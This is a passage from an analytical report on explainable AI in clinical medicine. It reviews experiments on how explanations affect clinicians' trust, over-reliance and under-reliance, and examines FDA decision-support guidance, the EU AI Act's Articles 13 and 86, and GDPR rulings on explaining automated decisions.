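|---|---|---|
| Doctors' average trust in the AI, out of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Correct decisions when the AI is right | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Correct decisions when the AI is wrong | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct decisions overall | 80 of 100 | 84 of 100 |

The first and last rows show an improvement with explanations, but the doctors also follow 12 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 8. At a hospital where the AI was right about only 60 patients in 100, doctors who behaved the same way would make 75 correct decisions without explanations and 73 with them.

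Measuring clinicians' trust in an AI doesn't show whether the AI is accurate or whether the trust is warranted. In the table, trust rises by two points although the AI is exactly as accurate as before. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) argues that clinicians need sufficient reason to believe a system is trustworthy. Trust is warranted when they have such a reason, but a questionnaire records only how much they trust the system. An explanation that raises trust equally in right and wrong outputs can't help a doctor tell which are right.

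Researchers can also infer trust from behaviour. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) counts an output as trusted if a physician gave it the highest of three ranks for reliance, then checks whether the output was correct. It compares two versions of an OpenAI model, one of which was agentic, meaning it could take several steps by itself before answering. Physicians trusted wrong answers 49 times with the agentic version and 67 times with the other, and distrusted correct answers 5 times with the agentic version and 37 times with the other. Most of the improvement therefore came from physicians distrusting fewer correct answers, which a single trust score would not have shown.

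### Explanations of a biased model

One of the largest experiments, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, appeared in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. Six cases came with AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations.

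Without AI, the clinicians' judgements were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, and chance could easily account for the difference between those two figures. Most of the drop without explanations came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have.

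The explanations for the biased model highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, which was supposed to reveal the bias. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model, and called the result surprising.

Attribution maps did help DeGrave and colleagues discover that a COVID-19 network was using the letters on X-rays. But those researchers were looking for faults in the network and could compare many maps. A clinician diagnosing one patient is looking for disease, and may not know that a highlighted patch outside the lungs can indicate a fault in the model. Training might help. The participants were also younger than average for their professions and answered a web survey, so the result may not apply to all clinicians.

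Another way to test explanations is to scramble them while keeping the advice the same. If doctors benefit as much from scrambled reasons as from real ones, the content of the reasons isn't what helps them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the reasons given for a recommended insulin dose without telling the doctors. The test used only ten cases, which is too few to be conclusive.

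### Annotated X-rays

In other experiments, explanations seem to help. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor reviewed eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. Half of the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists and by 3.4 points among the radiologists, though the radiologists' gain could have been due to chance.

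But every suggestion in this experiment was correct, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the suggestion, so the experiment could not separate accuracy from agreement. The arrows may have helped doctors see the abnormality, or they may just have made the advice more persuasive. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that participants in their previous study, which included wrong advice, often failed to reject it. The arrows were also an ideal kind of explanation because a senior radiologist had placed them, whereas software that draws a heat map can miss the lesion.

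The type of explanation also matters. In one experiment, 220 US physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was wrong in two of eight cases. Some saw boxes around the relevant areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference too small to be reliable.

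The boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The two groups didn't clearly differ in how useful they found the advice, so a survey alone would not have shown the effect. Because nobody in this experiment diagnosed the cases without AI, we can't tell how many of the mistakes came from the wrong advice, though a success rate of about one in four suggests that physicians rarely overruled it.

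### More trust, slightly more accuracy

Some explanations raise trust even when they barely change decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a network that names the features a dermatologist would look for, such as grey patterns, and outlines them on the image. They asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first without AI, then with the network's predictions, and finally with both its predictions and explanations.

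The AI's predictions raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, an increase that could have been due to chance. Clinicians followed the AI's errors 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. This difference could also have been due to chance, but plausible values ranged from a 1.2-point fall to a 10.9-point rise, so the experiment doesn't rule out substantial harm.

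Trust rose by an average of 17.5% and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. These percentages make the changes sound bigger than they were, since the average trust rating rose only from about 6.7 to 6.95. Chanda and colleagues presumably averaged the percentage change for each rating, which gives more weight to increases, because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100% but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as 50%.

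In the last phase, clinicians could see when the network's confidence was low, but this hardly changed their trust, which averaged 6.95 when confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low. They did trust the network slightly more when its explanation matched the reasons they had given earlier for the same image. That is understandable, but a matching explanation doesn't rule out that the doctor and the network are both wrong.

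Later work found a clearer benefit. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, reports that explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over a standard AI system. The dermatologists' eyes also stopped more often when a lesion was complex or they disagreed with the system, which suggests these cases took more mental effort.

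*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with heat maps as well. Again, the gain from adding heat maps could have been chance. In all three experiments, the explanations added less than three points, while in the two that also tested clinicians without AI, the predictions alone added five or six. The review rated only 8 of about 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, so there is little firm evidence about these small effects.

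### How doctors and the public respond

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of AI output in two experiments. Nature Medicine published it in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two. The table shows how much each kind of output changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

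| What people saw | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

As in the invented example, the outputs that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The overall differences between the four kinds of output were small enough to be chance, but written explanations probably did do more harm than bare predictions when the AI was wrong. If the gains and losses stayed the same, written explanations would be worse than bare predictions for any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

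In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had to name the disease in each image. This was much harder, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised this by 21.5 points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with only the prediction and 17.7 points with written explanations. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction, but in the 2025 version of the paper the gap could have been due to chance.

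The AI's wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, and Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. That may be partly true, but doctors who are nearly always wrong on their own have few correct answers to lose. If a doctor replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, her accuracy doesn't change, even though she has relied on the AI too much.

A similar problem affects the finding that people who deferred to the AI had been less accurate to begin with. Xu, Hu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. Someone who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the cases it got wrong would also count. The lead author says in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that those who could benefit most from AI are often the most easily led astray. That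 claim is plausible, but this measure only weakly supports it.

One clear advantage of written explanations was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can order another test or ask a specialist.

The experiments also varied whether participants answered before or after seeing the AI's answer. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share classified as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Xu, Hu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the output. Massachusetts General Hospital did the opposite with the density classifier, whose grade was already attached when radiologists opened a scan. The case for having clinicians answer first is still modest, because the order made no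 clear difference to final accuracy.

### Different forms of written reasons

The form of a written explanation may matter as much as whether there is one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases that combined text and images. GPT-4 gave some radiologists a diagnosis alone, some a list of the five most likely diagnoses, and others a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

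According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best and relied on the model more appropriately. Seeing a list of five diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors often use such lists themselves. This may be because a radiologist can check each claim about the image or the patient in step-by-step reasoning, while a list only gives her more diagnoses to choose from. A wrong answer also looks more reasonable beside several plausible ones. The result shows how useful the reasoning was to radiologists but doesn't establish whether it was faithful.

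### Rejecting good advice

Rejecting good advice can do more damage than following wrong advice, although much of the concern about explanations is about the latter. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan.

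Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice, and they tended to reject it when they were uncertain. Annotations reduced this under-reliance, especially for difficult cases with bleeding. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) appears to describe the same trial, published in The Lancet Digital Health. With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. At that ratio, a clinician who would be right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with the advice. This comparison combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the annotations alone.

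Under-reliance may have done more damage than over-reliance partly because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. It was right about 80% of the time, or on about 40 of the 50 scans. Someone who rejects one in ten correct predictions therefore makes four mistakes, as many as someone who follows four of the ten wrong ones. The same habit of doubting an AI system causes more mistakes as the system becomes more accurate. But this comparison counts a missed bleed and a false alarm as one mistake each, though their consequences for a patient are very different.

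The annotations didn't clearly save time either. Doctors read each scan about two seconds faster with correct, annotated advice than without AI, a difference that could have been chance. Checking an annotation takes effort, so a doctor who saved a lot of time might be skipping the check.

### Information about reliability

Clinicians could also be told how often the system is right, instead of the reasons for its output. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study of 272 people, not necessarily clinicians, that compared five ways of describing an AI system's performance. Telling people its overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but telling them how it had done on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

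If there were enough similar patients to measure, this kind of record would show a doctor the failure in the earlier example, where a network is 95% accurate but always wrong about a rare lung disease.

The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn how much to rely on a system by seeing how well it performs, rather than from explanations. This gives some support to relying on tested accuracy, provided that the tests are specific enough.

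### What clinicians and patients ask for

Clinicians seem to want practical guidance more than an account of a network's calculation. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance measures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next. The clinicians' needs varied by role. They also learned about systems by trying them out.

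The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, but said they had little legal or organisational support when an output was uncertain or wrong. Although sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, they suggest that even a perfect explanation would leave some of the clinicians' questions unanswered, such as whom to call when the system seems to be failing.

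Patients may prefer different kinds of explanation than physicians do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment that used clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied than physicians with counterfactual explanations, perhaps because patients want to know what they could change to get a different result. Counterfactuals can be bad advice about treatment, so satisfaction with them is a poor guide to whether they are safe.

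The skin experiments suggest that a fluent explanation could also persuade patients of a wrong diagnosis. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* proposes that AI tools instead help patients prepare for an appointment by setting out what they have noticed, what is still uncertain and what they want to ask.

### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments differ partly because the advice was right more often in some than in others. It was always right in the experiment with arrows on X-rays and right about 80% of the time in the head CT trial, while Jabbour and colleagues deliberately included a biased model. An explanation that only made people agree with the advice more often would do very well in the X-ray experiment, fairly well in the CT trial and badly with the biased model.

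The accuracy of the advice may also explain the conflicting results about expertise. Non-radiologists gained more than radiologists from the arrows, but in the melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians with more experience of skin imaging gained slightly more from explanations. People can benefit from an explanation simply by agreeing when all the advice is right, but if some of it is wrong, they need the skill to check the explanation against the image. Radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were already right about most of the X-rays.

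Explanations differ in how easily people can check them. An arrow or annotation shows a doctor where to look for the abnormality herself. A heat map over irrelevant tissue is useful only to someone who knows that it reveals a fault in the model. The small benefits in the melanoma and head CT experiments are consistent with explanations being more useful when they are easier to check, although no experiment here isolated that effect.

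It is also unclear how well these results apply to patient care. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular professionals, warns that many evaluations use lay participants or tasks too simple to represent real work. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that radiographers and students were less accurate than expected. They viewed the images on their own devices and couldn't go back to an earlier image during an examination. Primary care doctors in the skin experiment had a photograph but no medical history, and they could not examine the patient.

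In a hospital, a doctor has more information but less time than in an experiment, and she may be legally responsible for the result. She may also see thousands of outputs from the same system. Over a year, she could learn which kinds of patient it gets wrong, or she could stop looking at its explanations. An experiment with eight or twelve cases per person can't show which is more likely.

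## What medical device and data protection law asks for

Legal rules partly determine what a company has to tell hospitals when it sells them a neural network. A rule might require an explanation of each output, an explanation that a particular reader can understand, or only information about how well the system performs. US and EU rules include some requirements of each kind, and clinicians and patients receive different information under them.

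### When software can avoid device regulation in the US

In the US, explanations matter most for software whose maker wants to keep it outside medical device regulation. In 2016, Congress removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of that law. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It isn't binding, but it tells companies how the agency intends to act. Software escapes the definition only if it meets four criteria:

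1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing her judgement.
4. It enables her to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

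The density classifier fails the first criterion because it analyses mammograms. A better explanation couldn't change this, since software has to meet all four criteria. Its maker must therefore meet the requirements for devices, which concern safety and effectiveness and don't depend on whether a radiologist can follow the calculation. By contrast, software that analyses radiologists' written reports of the same mammograms may not be a device.

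A risk score that uses ordinary records has a better chance of avoiding FDA oversight. One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking status, blood pressure and one blood test. The agency thinks software fails the third criterion if it gives a single specific output instead of a list of options. But it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, which it says is the case for this score. The same score would come under FDA oversight if it predicted events in the next 24 hours, or if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation.

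### What a professional must be able to review

The FDA recommends that the maker meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose, intended patients and required inputs. The maker should also describe in plain language how developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant facts and any missing or unexpected inputs.

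Most of this information describes performance and its limits. A doctor could learn that a score comes from machine learning, that the training data included few patients over 80, and that this patient's blood pressure is missing, and still not know why the score is high. However, the FDA adds that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient will help a professional understand the basis of a recommendation.

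One of its examples shows how these demands combine. The software uses medical records, including the latest mammography report, to list follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA judges that it fails the fourth criterion for three reasons:

- Its maker doesn't adequately disclose which information from the records it uses.
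- Clinicians can't see whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity.
- Clinicians get no information about the key variables behind a recommendation.

Only the last of these is about explaining an output. The FDA bases its verdict on all three together, so the example doesn't show whether a well-tested score with fully disclosed inputs would fail only because its output isn't explained. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises companies that the more of a "black box" their software is to professionals, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device.

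Suppose one company sells the additive model for pneumonia and another sells an opaque network with the same inputs. The first can use the model's graphs to show a doctor which inputs raised her patient's score. The second can list the inputs with the largest Shapley values, and might claim that these are the key variables. The guidance sets no standard for how faithful the list must be. Because the sign of a Shapley value can depend on the baseline, two vendors could disagree about whether an input raised or lowered the same output.

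Both pneumonia products might fail anyway, because the FDA doesn't accept that a professional can review the basis of a recommendation when she has to make a critical decision quickly. A sepsis alarm fails partly for this reason. A score for the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant can pass, because it supports planning. The decision whether to admit a pneumonia patient is somewhere in between in urgency. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth in 2026, but still hasn't clarified which decisions are time-critical.

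Under the time limit, whether a reader can review something depends on who she is and on her circumstances, much as understanding does in this report. A formula that a doctor could check in ten quiet minutes may be useless to her in an emergency department.

The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The experiment with the deliberately biased model gives some reason to doubt that a chance to review will prevent it. The agency says developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases", but for software that relies on this criterion to stay unregulated, it would be reasonable to expect them in most cases.

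In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for machine learning software that counts as a medical device, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development and performance, and its logic *when available*. Performance is therefore a standard part of transparency, but a maker may not have the logic to share. The principles define explainability as the degree to which someone can explain the logic in a way that people can understand, which merges two ideas that Erasmus and colleagues separate. In announcing the principles, the FDA (2024) said that information affecting patients' risks and outcomes should reach everyone who might interact with the device, including health care providers and payers. The principles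 are guidance, so they don't give patients a right to demand anything.

### Article 13 of the EU's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. Diagnostic software generally needs such an assessment under EU device law. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes recruitment and credit scoring, along with a few medical uses such as triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare.

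Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. "Interpret" here means making sense of an output, not turning one explanation into another. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. "Where applicable", they must also describe any features that help explain the system's output and give information for interpreting it.

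This wording allows two readings. On the stricter one, a hospital can interpret the grade "dense" only if it can find out what in the image led to it. On the looser one, the hospital only needs to know what the four categories mean, how often the classifier agrees with radiologists and where it tends to fail. The words "where applicable" seem to favour the looser reading, which would let companies sell opaque networks with good instructions. Technical standards could settle which reading applies, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

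Hospitals can't yet rely on Article 13 in any case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers passed in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, largely because of the missing standards:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 13 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as a breast density classifier | 2 August 2028 |
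| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, even if already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption in the third row could cover many products for years. A company that first sells a density classifier in the EU in July 2028 can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 13. How long a product stays exempt may depend on whether retraining a network on new images counts as a significant change, and on which public hospitals count as public authorities.

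The amendment also lets the European Commission limit Article 13 and several other duties for products such as medical devices, in cases where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so it is not yet certain how much of Article 13 will apply to a medical image classifier.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 13 is for hospitals, while Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

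This right covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A woman whose mammogram gets the wrong density grade can't use it, because the classifier is high-risk only as a medical device. A patient whom triage software sends to the back of the queue could use it, even if that software is also a device. This difference has no obvious medical reason, since a missed tumour can do at least as much harm as a long wait.

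Even where Article 86 applies, it requires an explanation of the *hospital's decision*. A hospital might answer that the software put the patient in the third of five categories, that a nurse reviewed her symptoms and agreed, and that patients in that category wait up to an hour. This clearly explains the software's role, but not why the network put her in the third category. It is unsettled whether the "main elements" of a decision include the reasons for the network's output, and the answer may depend on how much the nurse contributed.

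The date from which Article 86 applies is also uncertain. Lawmakers didn't postpone it, so read alone, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But they did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the exemption for systems already on the market covers deployers as well as makers. Together, these provisions seem to leave patients with little to invoke before December 2027, though a court could disagree.

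### Why a formula isn't enough under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives European patients a different right: to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. AlgoSoc points out that Article 86 applies only when the GDPR doesn't already provide an explanation.

In the leading case, C-203/22, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after the company Dun & Bradstreet assessed her credit automatically. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving her meaningful information, and another court, in Vienna, had to decide what the company should tell her. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking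 law, reports that the Vienna court thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula behind the score.

The EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that a formula wouldn't be enough. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. This is meant to let her understand and challenge the decision. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that a detailed description of every step doesn't meet the requirement either.

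Suppose a hospital used the small network to decide who gets an appointment, and flagged the patient with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. Under the ruling, it wouldn't be enough to give her the three equations, which are a formula, or the nine-line deduction, which describes every step. It would help her more to learn that a counts twice as much as b for patients like her, and that she wouldn't have been flagged with a below about 0.467. The Court of Justice of the European Union itself suggests information like this threshold, saying it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

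Of all these rules, this one comes closest to the distinction between explaining an output and understanding the explanation. The Court objects that an algorithm isn't a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". Erasmus and colleagues could say that the formula explains the score but the customer can't understand it. Páez could say that something unintelligible was never an explanation. The Court didn't need to choose between these views, because on either one CK still lacks an intelligible explanation.

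The ruling also seems to require that the explanation be true, since it must describe the principles the company actually applied. It's unclear whether a surrogate model that only approximates the network would qualify, or a language model's stated reasons when they don't reflect how it reached its answer. For a network with millions of weights, there may be no explanation that is both concise and true to the calculation. The press release doesn't specify which requirement should then take priority.

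In medicine, the GDPR right is also limited because it covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If a doctor reads a scan herself and then considers the network's grade, the right probably does not apply. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can count as an automated decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a hospital whose staff almost always follow a computer-generated waiting list may owe its patients an explanation, even though a person approves each place on the list.

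In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. The company must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A hospital that has bought a closed product may not have that information, so it would be wise to secure the vendor's help in the purchase contract.
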